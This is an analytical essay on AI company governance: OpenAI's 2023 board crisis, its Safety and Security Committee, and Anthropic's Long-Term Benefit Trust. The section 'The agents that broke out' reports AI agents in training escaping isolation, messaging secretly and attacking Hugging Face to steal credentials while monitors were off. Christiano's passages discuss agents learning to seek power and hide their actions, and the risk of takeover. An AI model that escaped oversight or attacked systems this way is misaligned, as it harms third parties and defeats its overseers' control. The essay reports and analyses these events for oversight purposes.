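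If this is the main explanation, a future board could do much better by investigating first, hiring its own lawyers and publishing specific reasons. But the 2023 board would have had difficulty keeping an investigation secret. Every interview would have raised the chance that Altman heard about the plan, and in October he had discussed a director's removal with one of her colleagues. A board that wants time to investigate a chief executive probably needs a way to do it openly, for instance by suspending him while outside lawyers report.

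Money may also have motivated the employees' protest, since they owned shares. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* suggests that the protest would have meant more if they had not stood to profit from a company valued at $80 billion to $90 billion. During the crisis, an OpenAI executive estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. The $25 billion averages about $32 million for each of about 770 employees, though their actual holdings were surely very unequal.

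Employees with that much at stake have nearly the same interest as investors, and a better explanation from the board might not have moved them. But financial motives are hard to separate from loyalty or fear for the company's work. Sutskever, who had about $4 billion in shares, testified that losing them did not worry him and that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Financial motives would also matter less in a dispute over delaying a launch, because a six-week wait would put far less of the staff's wealth at risk than the company's collapse.

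Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Employees who quit in protest normally lose their salary and may be the only ones to go, but everyone at OpenAI had another job waiting, with the same colleagues and the same boss. Investors had little formal say over the nonprofit (Fortune, 2023), but they provided its capital. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the board and having Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, approve the new one. If the offer was decisive, a board that wants the power to overrule its chief executive should ask major investors to agree in advance not to hire the staff during a dispute. It should also avoid depending on a single investor, though this is difficult for companies that need billions of dollars of computing power.

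The directors also lacked a successor who would defend their decision. Murati had supplied much of the evidence behind it, but Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that she had. According to Toner, Murati said she would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, and did not realize that her own support would do the most to legitimize the decision.

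Murati, however, said in June 2026 that she had to act quickly once she realised the decision to remove Altman could be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise, according to a Chinese report of her remarks, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She has also said her complaints about Altman were entirely about management. The directors seem to have given her his job without establishing whether she wanted him replaced or only wanted him to behave better.

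The text messages that Field describes help separate these causes. Early on the Monday, Murati told Altman that the directors "don’t care if everyone quits". Later that morning she told a Microsoft executive that the directors were close to resigning, and mentioned that Sutskever had signed the letter. This suggests that the directors gave way when Microsoft's offer made the staff's departure a real prospect. Poor preparation and the lack of a successor better explain why almost nobody inside the company supported the board by then.

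The choice of successor was probably the easiest of these problems to fix. If Murati had told the staff on the Friday what she had told the directors, some employees might have waited for more facts. If the directors had asked her beforehand to do this and she had refused, they would have learned before acting how little support they had.

### Losing a seat and losing a decision

Toner's paper and Altman's dismissal exposed different weaknesses. After Toner publicly criticised the company in the paper, she depended on her fellow directors to keep her seat. A rule that directors could be removed only for serious misconduct, or only by an outside body, would have protected her.

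The same rule would have made little difference in November, because the directors who dismissed Altman had a lawful majority throughout. They gave up their seats because they could not run the company without its staff. Toner and McCauley concluded from this that governments must regulate AI companies. A narrower conclusion is that a board needs some support among staff and investors before it uses its strongest power.

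The case is less informative about ordinary safety decisions. If Weller's board postponed a launch, the chief executive would keep his job, so employees would have no ousted leader to bring back and little reason to resign together. OpenAI's directors never tried to stop a particular product in 2023, so their defeat does not show whether the staff would have accepted such a decision.

### Why D'Angelo kept his seat

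D'Angelo had opposed Altman as much as the others had. He was probably the director who asked Sutskever to write the memo, and he signed the dismissal. Altman had tried to remove him seven months earlier, so it is very unlikely that D'Angelo kept his seat because Altman considered him an ally.

A better explanation is that, under the bylaws, only the sitting directors could elect new ones. Altman's supporters needed their cooperation to install a different board, so the directors could ask for something in return, and keeping one of their own on the board would have been an obvious request. D'Angelo was also the one negotiating. Altman told Murati in messages that weekend that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree on a new membership, and that he and Nadella had rejected D'Angelo's proposal. D'Angelo ran a technology company, which was closer to the commercial background Altman wanted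 in directors, and he had not published anything critical of OpenAI.

D'Angelo's survival on the board is weak evidence that dissent is safe, because he kept his seat in a bargain in which three other dissenters gave up theirs. A director who objects alone would have nothing comparable to trade. It is also unclear how much he still opposed Altman afterward. In March 2024, when the board consisted of D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers, Taylor announced that it had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. D'Angelo may have found WilmerHale's review persuasive or decided that a second fight was hopeless.

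## Safety directors at OpenAI since 2025

By late 2025, D'Angelo belonged to the four-person Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The nonprofit's board set up the committee in 2024. Its powers became harder to take away in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California made them a condition of not opposing OpenAI's reorganisation.

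An earlier plan from December 2024 would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder with no control over the business. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against that plan, described its replacement in *OpenAI*, a November 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The attorneys general could demand changes because they supervise charities. In the version they accepted, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC.

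### What the attorneys general obtained

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. The Foundation keeps both powers for as long as it holds the shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. Whitmer's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that two-thirds of the company's other investors can also remove PBC directors.

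At an ordinary PBC, Weller would have to balance danger to the public against shareholders' returns. OpenAI's PBC directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety or security questions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. An OpenAI director who wants to delay a launch therefore doesn't have to show that the delay is worth the lost revenue.

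The SSC, a committee of the Foundation, oversees safety in model development and release across the whole enterprise. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Its strongest power, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), is to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds, so management cannot defeat an objection just by pointing to those thresholds.

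Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. Their main value is that OpenAI can no longer quietly withdraw that authority.

The weakest part of the design is the overlap between the two boards, because the shared directors help run the business and also supervise it on the public's behalf. In October 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, this was meant to "avoid fragmented governance". Two more people joined both boards in July 2026, bringing the overlap to nine of the Foundation's ten directors.

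Many of them have a commercial interest in OpenAI or its market. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update by Whitmer and four other advocates, counts six of the ten. For example, D'Angelo's company Quora is a large customer of OpenAI, and both July appointees run companies that buy from it. California required a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but let the board decide whether a member's outside interests compromise independence.

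The attorneys general also secured rights to information. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available to meet with it every quarter.

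None of these terms clearly requires OpenAI to report that the SSC has objected to a release, that management has resisted, or that a safety director has lost a seat. An attorney general could ask about all three at a meeting, and Delaware's broader right to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" might cover a director's removal. But a dissenter who wanted the state's help would probably have to rely on an attorney general asking about the dispute.

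### Who can remove a member of the committee

The agreements protect the committee much better than they protect its members. Abolishing the SSC's power to halt a release would probably breach the California memorandum, which neither side can end alone, but replacing the committee's members probably would not. The agreements require the chair to sit on the Foundation's board and stay off the PBC's, but they give nobody a fixed term or a right to a hearing.

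The Foundation's current bylaws do not appear to be public. If it kept the nonprofit's original rule, a majority of its directors can remove a colleague at any time without giving a reason. The Foundation has had 11 directors since Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026, so removal would take six votes. The nine who also sit on the PBC's board would have enough votes to remove Christiano or Kolter. Investors could not remove either of them, because their two-thirds vote applies only to PBC directors.

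Delaware boards normally choose their own committees, so a majority could also take a director off the SSC while leaving him on the board, or add committee members to outvote him. Changes to the committee's "authority" trigger notice to California, but neither step would clearly count as one.

The table shows the votes based on the autumn 2026 membership, assuming that everyone votes, that simple majorities apply unless a source gives another rule, and that Christiano's arrival brought the SSC to five members.

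| Decision | Who votes | Votes needed | Do Kolter and Christiano vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or halt a release | SSC | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Remove a Foundation director | Foundation board | 6 of 11 | Yes |
| Take a member off the SSC | Foundation board | 6 of 11 | Yes |
| Remove a PBC director | Foundation board | 6 of 11 | Yes |
| Remove a PBC director | Other investors | Two-thirds | No |
| Dismiss the chief executive | PBC's non-employee directors | 6 of 8 | No |

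The last row reflects a change OpenAI made during the reorganisation. Dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks, so three of the eight can keep Altman in his job. The Foundation's board could replace the PBC's directors first, but nine of the 11 people voting would be deciding whether to replace themselves.

The structure does help a dissenting director in a dispute about one launch, though. Weller needs three allies among six colleagues on her own board, but on the SSC she would need only two among four. Those four all have a duty to put safety first, and the chief executive would have no vote.

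### Paul Christiano joins the board

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. As a government adviser, he recuses himself from matters that involve OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The old board had considered him for a seat in 2023, when it could not agree on new members.

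Christiano votes only at the Foundation and on its committee. At the PBC he is a non-voting observer, so he can attend board meetings but cannot vote on the budget, the strategy or the chief executive. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* had reported that he was joining both boards. California's memorandum guarantees the SSC's chair, Kolter, all the information that PBC directors regularly receive, and any further information they receive on safety. It does not guarantee this to other observers, so Christiano's access may depend on what the company or Kolter chooses to share.

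Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before Delaware's one-year deadline for having at least two Foundation directors who were not on the PBC's board, and he was the second. California's wording calls for "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to that role. On a strict reading, one of the directors on both boards should have given up a PBC seat. OpenAI added a new person instead, and all nine directors who were on both boards stayed on both.

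On the day he joined, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he did not think the industry, explicitly including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

He argued that companies may soon automate AI research, and that the automated researchers could then improve their successors faster and faster. Companies also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which he thought may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. If research accelerated this way before anyone could prevent that behavior, he expected people to lose control permanently. He thought developers could reduce the danger by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risks, but that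 governments would have to coordinate to bring it down to an acceptable level.

He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the other SSC members' seriousness encouraged him. People inside OpenAI shared some of his worries, since he cited a post by its chief scientist. The statement was therefore a public warning, but it showed little opposition to the company.

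In a November podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He thought the chance would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year unless the industry slowed down. The 4% and 10% figures answer slightly different questions, but his concern had clearly grown in ten weeks. One reason he gave was that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

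He also called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because the improvements could be stolen. If a rival or hostile state stole a better method, he argued, the company that developed it could no longer make the world safer by slowing down, because the thief could race ahead. He said unsophisticated intruders had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He thought repairs would take months, possibly six to 12.

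This counts as dissent, since OpenAI's business depends on better training methods and Christiano wants it to stop developing them. The dissent is mild, though, because he addressed the whole industry, accused no colleague of anything, and named no OpenAI decision that he had voted against. He acknowledged that few people shared his view and did not disclose where anyone at either company stood.

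### What speaking as a private citizen protects

Christiano told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views. Without that disclaimer, investors and officials might have taken his 10% estimate for OpenAI's, or his call for a pause as a hint that the SSC was about to order one. The disclaimer also lets his colleagues disagree without appearing to reverse a board decision.

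The capacity in which he spoke does little to protect his seat. If the original removal rule survives, his colleagues can vote him out without a reason. The constitutional right to free speech restrains governments, not private boards. The headline of Constantin's article suggests that readers ignore the capacity in which a director speaks, and Altman's complaint about Toner's paper showed that a chief executive may ignore it too.

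The disclaimer also doesn't release Christiano from his duty to keep board information confidential. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Christiano came closest to breaching that duty when he talked about intruders. But Patel could cite researchers who had reached OpenAI's internal code, so at least part of the story was already public.

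Christiano's best defence is probably the Foundation's purpose. Under the California terms, its directors must act in support of the mission, and he can argue that a warning about losing control of AI does that. A director of an ordinary company who called on the whole industry to stop improving its product would find it much harder to show loyalty. The argument would help Christiano in court or with an attorney general, but it would help less if six colleagues voted for someone else.

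OpenAI has not publicly replied to the interview, as far as is known. Constantin's article described him on 17 November as a member of both the Foundation's board and its safety committee. That was one day after the interview appeared and about a week after he gave a similar warning in a public lecture in Toronto.

### Releases that the committee delayed

When the reorganisation went through, critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the deal was meant to give the SSC a "pretty active role".

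Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the SSC had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. He is not known to have described any release that the SSC refused outright.

The SSC's two formal delays compare well with the record of other boards. Korean boards rejected, postponed or changed about 1% of the proposals they received. When Kolter testified, the SSC had existed for almost two years, and it would have had to review 200 releases for two delays to be that rare. The comparison makes the committee look somewhat better than it should, because Korean boards vote on many routine matters, while the SSC's purpose is to look for danger.

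The two delays are also hard to judge without knowing which models they affected, how long they lasted and what OpenAI changed in the meantime. A request to wait three days for a missing report is very different from a demand to hold back a finished product for two months. Kolter spoke of "requesting" delays both in court and to Fortune, although the committee can require them. The difference between requesting and requiring may not matter if management always agrees, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if management refused.

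### The agents that broke out

The SSC's hardest known test involved unreleased OpenAI models. In May 2026, AI agents in training found a way to reach the internet without permission, and agents meant to be isolated from each other began to exchange messages. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of their tests but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it, which wiped the message board, and resumed the tests three days later.

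The agents regained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and stole its internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had announced the break-in and gone to the police. OpenAI later acknowledged that its systems for monitoring its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

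The SSC appears to have published nothing about the episode. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation, but by September the company had not disclosed whether the members had heard about the earlier warning signs or what they did afterwards. OpenAI paused some of the training and testing of Astra, its next model, in August and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It is unclear whether the SSC asked for the pause or approved the restart.

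The episode also showed that the committee's best-known power, halting a release, does not help when the danger arises during training, months before anyone proposes a launch. The SSC also oversees development, and its right of approval might well cover how OpenAI tests a dangerous model. But OpenAI has not published the contract that contains this right, or explained what it counts as a decision about safety and security.

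Christiano's proposal has the same problem, because a pause on better training algorithms would apply to research rather than to a release. He and two allies could probably hold back a particular model, but it is much less certain that they could order the research to stop.

### Lack of will or quiet influence

Whitmer accepted from the start that the SSC had real powers, but he worried that four part-time volunteers would have to use them against a company and investors with enormous sums at stake. He thought the members might be quite a good team, but considered a committee without its own staff a serious danger. By September 2026, he and his co-authors could find no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help it oversee the PBC, although it had hired people to give away money.

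A committee without staff mostly learns what management tells it, and a member cannot object to a warning sign she doesn't know about. The PBC must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. So the SSC could probably get help if that board insisted. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grant-making organisation. The Foundation's board supervises the PBC's safety work, so his description is odd and gives some support to Whitmer's worry.

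The lack of pushback may instead mean that management takes the SSC seriously, since an effective committee would look much the same from outside. If management repairs a model in response to the SSC's questions before the final review, there is no refusal to report. Managers who expect an objection may also delay a launch themselves, and nobody would credit the committee. Private influence of this kind was common in the Israeli minutes, and Kolter's account of delays that began with a request for data fits the pattern.

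It could also mean that the SSC has only asked for things management was willing to give. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against the favourable reading, since a committee with strong quiet influence over development might have insisted on working monitors before such tests began. But the members may never have learned that the monitors were off. In that case, the problem would be a lack of information more than a lack of courage, and appointing braver directors would not fix it.

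OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a list of the SSC's interventions, including how long each delay lasted and what changed. The PBC must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain asked it to include these details in the first report, which was due soon after October 2026. Christiano similarly wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that quiet influence does not meet even if it is real.

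### What a few months on the board can show

Christiano's first ten weeks show that an OpenAI safety director can publicly call for a pause without losing the seat at once. They show little about whether he could keep it for years. Suppose there are two kinds of board. A tolerant one has a 5% chance of removing an outspoken director in any year, and a hostile one has a 50% chance. Both figures are invented. Over ten weeks, he would survive 99% of the time on the tolerant board and 88% of the time on the hostile one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the board is tolerant at

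0.99 / (0.99 + 0.88) ≈ 0.53.

That is only slightly above 50%. If he were still there after three years of similar criticism, the same calculation would give 87%.

His survival may show even less than this, because removing him would have been unusually awkward. The Foundation had welcomed him as someone who would challenge "prevailing assumptions", so a quick dismissal would have been embarrassing. The attorneys general also require the Foundation to have two directors who are not on the PBC's board, and removing him would have left it with one. And OpenAI was planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, when a public fight over safety would be expensive. The two-director requirement will last, but a more agreeable replacement would also satisfy it.

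Christiano's criticism has also done the company little harm so far. It would be a harder case if he and two colleagues voted to hold back a model that OpenAI had promised to customers. Management would then have a reason to want him gone, and it could wait until he was up for re-election. The nonprofit's original bylaws had directors stand for election every year, and if that rule survives, his colleagues must decide by about September 2027 whether to re-elect him. Directors in China who dissented were also most at risk of losing their seats when their terms came up for renewal.

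## Trust-appointed directors at Anthropic

Christiano's colleagues at the OpenAI Foundation decide whether he stays on its board. At Anthropic, most directors' seats depend on a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose five trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company. Christiano was one of the first five trustees when Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023. The trustees elect and remove directors but do not run the company. In October 2026, the trust and the board each had an empty seat.

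### How the trust came to elect a majority

In 2023 Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create a class of stock called Class T, all of which the trust holds. The stock earns nothing, but it lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. Morley and colleagues, who designed the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, wrote that the number would start at one director out of five and rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four.

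The company's plan to sell shares to the public adds a second special share. Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, receives one Class F share just before the sale closes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The public buys Class A shares, whose holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

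The founders' power can lapse. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

The table shows the board before the listing. It relies on *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that reconstructed the board from the certificate and company announcements.

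| Director | Position | Who elected the director |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors' representative | Holders of voting preferred shares |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix, lead independent director | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The trust |
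| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026 | The trust |

Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the trust, so loops inferred his place in the table by elimination. Liddell and Narasimhan are the board's safety directors because they make up its safety and risk committee. Neither is an AI researcher, though Anthropic notes that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He therefore has extensive experience with products whose tests must be checked by someone outside the company before they can be sold.

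### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones to one-year terms after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only original trustee left. The trustees later chose Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October.

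None of the four trustees is an AI safety specialist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". That may be enough for choosing sensible directors, but the lack of safety expertise is a weakness when a director and the chief executive disagree about a test result and the trustees have to decide which of them to believe. The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need, but it may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' secrets.

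*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat fell vacant when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who became a trustee in January 2026, left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His move tests the trust's independence from management. Trustees hold no equity, so they don't get richer when Anthropic's value rises, but a trustee who hoped for a well-paid job at the company would have a reason to avoid annoying the chief executive. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar. Still, a rule that barred Anthropic from employing former trustees for a few years would remove the doubt with few drawbacks.

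### If a trust-elected director opposed a launch

If the trust gives Weller the vacant seat and she opposes a launch, she would need three allies to stop it in a vote of all seven directors. The other three directors elected by the trust would be enough, even if both Amodeis and Razavi voted for the launch.

While the seat is empty, the board has six votes, so if the trust's three directors oppose a launch and the other three support it, the vote is tied. Under the certificate that loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Management can therefore win even when every director elected by the trust votes against it. The trust's directors seem to have held a working majority only from 14 April, when Narasimhan joined, until Kreps left in May. The trust had not replaced Kreps by early October.

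The trustees have no vote on the launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only indirectly. Unlike OpenAI's SSC, which can halt a release, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors to halt it or elect new ones who would. They receive advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but apparently not of an ordinary launch.

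If Weller loses the vote, the people she has offended would have difficulty removing her from the board. Neither the founders' Class F share nor the Class A shares carry a vote on directors elected by the trust, so ordinarily only the trust can remove her. The trustees probably decide by simple majority, in which case three of the current four would have to vote against her. At OpenAI, by contrast, the directors who outvoted her might be able to remove her themselves.

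Management would have to work through the trustees. The chief executive could tell them that Weller is uninformed or impossible to work with, and they would have to judge this partly on information from the chief executive's own staff. The chief executive also gives his views whenever they choose a new trustee, which they do every year because terms last one year. He cannot dictate their choice, but over several years he could help bring in trustees who think more like him.

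Weller could also keep her seat but lose influence. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require an independent nominating committee. The Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, says Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the company's president, on the committee. Nominating committees often recommend who sits on a board's other committees. If Anthropic's does, Amodei will have a say in whether Weller joins the safety and risk committee.

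Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, but they can still put pressure on the board because they also finance the company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to missing one. If a postponed launch put the money in doubt, Weller's colleagues would have a strong reason to vote against her, even though Google could not remove any of them.

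### How shareholders could override the trust

Shareholders who cannot remove Weller might still take away the trust's power to keep her. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the board could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, so that route has presumably closed. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

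The designers called this last route a failsafe and made the required supermajority rise as the trust gained power. Neither they nor Anthropic's 2023 post gave the percentage. It is usually reported as 85%, but that figure is unconfirmed. In the September 2026 certificate, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust. This suggested that any such rule was in the trust's own agreement, which was unpublished at the time.

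The 85% figure may also be out of date. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, which is a very different test from the consent of 85% of all shareholders. Non-founder employees are to receive another special class of stock, Class E, which carries votes on a few matters and has no financial value.

If an 85% rule still applies, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block a change, so the rule's effect depends on which shares count. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The founders own about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion together. Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, and the example assumes Amazon holds the full 12%.

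| Votes that count | Founders' share | Could the founders block a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Every share, voting or not | 10% | Only with holders of another 5% or so, such as Amazon |
| Voting shares only, leaving out Amazon's 12% and the 5% in Anthropic's charitable fund | 12% | Only with holders of another 3% or so |
| The same voting shares plus the Class F share | 56% | Yes, alone |

The second row understates the founders' share of the vote, because Google's non-voting shares should also be excluded from the total. If non-voting shares made up more than about 34% of the company, the founders could block a change even without the Class F share.

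In the third row, the Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes and the founders' ordinary shares carry about 6%. Reaching 85% would require another 28.9 points, about two-thirds of the 43.9 that everyone else holds.

So outside investors would find it hard to weaken the trust while the founders supported it. That helps Weller if the founders back her against investors angry about lost revenue. But in a dispute over a launch, the founders are likely to be her main opponents. If Mowshowitz is right, they need only win over the employees, many of whom may have a financial interest in the launch. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit to reverse their board's decision, whereas Anthropic's staff could help overrule the trust while keeping their jobs.

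An override would be a drastic response to one delayed product. It would be public, would probably take longer than the delay, and would damage the company's claim that an independent body holds it to its mission. But if the trustees believed the trust would lose its powers if they supported Weller through three or four disputes, they might quietly replace her after the second.

### The designers' case and its critics

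Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that public benefit corporation status lets directors protect the public but still leaves shareholders to choose the directors. It argued in 2023 that this limitation matters more when a company's decisions do great harm to people who never did business with it, and that AI might cause greater harms of this kind than any before. Anthropic intended the trust for rare decisions with such effects and did not expect it to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy.

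The argument is persuasive about investors. If Weller's delay costs investors money, the people who decide on her next term still lose nothing by it, and they have a legal duty to weigh the public's interests.

Critics long complained that outsiders could not check how the trust worked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that shareholders could overrule the trustees fairly easily, since Anthropic had not published the threshold for doing so. In early October 2026 loops was still asking for the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might commit the trust to electing particular people. Anthropic has since answered part of this complaint. Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its S-1, so shareholders and journalists can now read terms that the company kept private for three years.

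Critics also worry that the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, can sue to enforce the trust. Somebody needs that right, because the trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees ignored it. But the purpose includes a fair balance with shareholders' financial interests, so investors could argue that trustees who kept re-electing a director like Weller had ignored that balance. The investors might well lose, but the lawsuit would still be unpleasant for the four trustees, who have no money at stake.

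A more basic complaint is that the trust has never visibly used its power against management. Its defenders can reply, as defenders of the SSC can, that executives may avoid proposals they expect to lose. To distinguish this from deference to management, one would have to examine decisions on which a safety-minded board and a commercially minded chief executive would probably have disagreed.

### Three decisions in 2026

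In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development even if its competitors kept going. Critics saw this as a serious retreat, and the organisers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

This is the best available test, because the company was loosening a limit on itself and a safety director might have been expected to object. No director or trustee is known to have objected publicly. The directors elected by the trust probably could not have blocked the change, because Narasimhan had not yet joined and there were at most three of them on the board.

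They may also have agreed with it. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that slowing down is useful only if the whole industry does it, and a director who cares about safety could believe that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. But directors who disagreed and expected to lose would have had good reason to keep quiet, as in Warther's model, so their silence is compatible with either explanation. Kreps resigned three months later, but loops presumes this was due to a conflict of interest, and there is no sign that he left in protest.

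Unlike the directors, the trustees could have published an objection without winning a board vote, and they could have replaced the directors they had appointed with people who opposed the change. They let the decision pass without using either power, whether or not they had strong objections.

Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model is a weaker test of whether directors can dissent, because management chose the cautious course and the board didn't have to overrule it. The directors may have asked for the limits or only heard about them afterwards. No public account of their role is known.

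Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, raises the same difficulty. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The cost to Anthropic may be considerable, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

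The timing is a little surprising, because a month earlier Mowshowitz was convinced after reading the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Pressure from directors or trustees could explain the change, as could public criticism, a security review or Amodei's own judgement. No evidence favours the board over the other explanations. Even if the directors did press for the delay, a chief executive who agreed to it would have had no reason to want them gone, so the episode would show that they had influence but not whether they could dissent and stay on the board.

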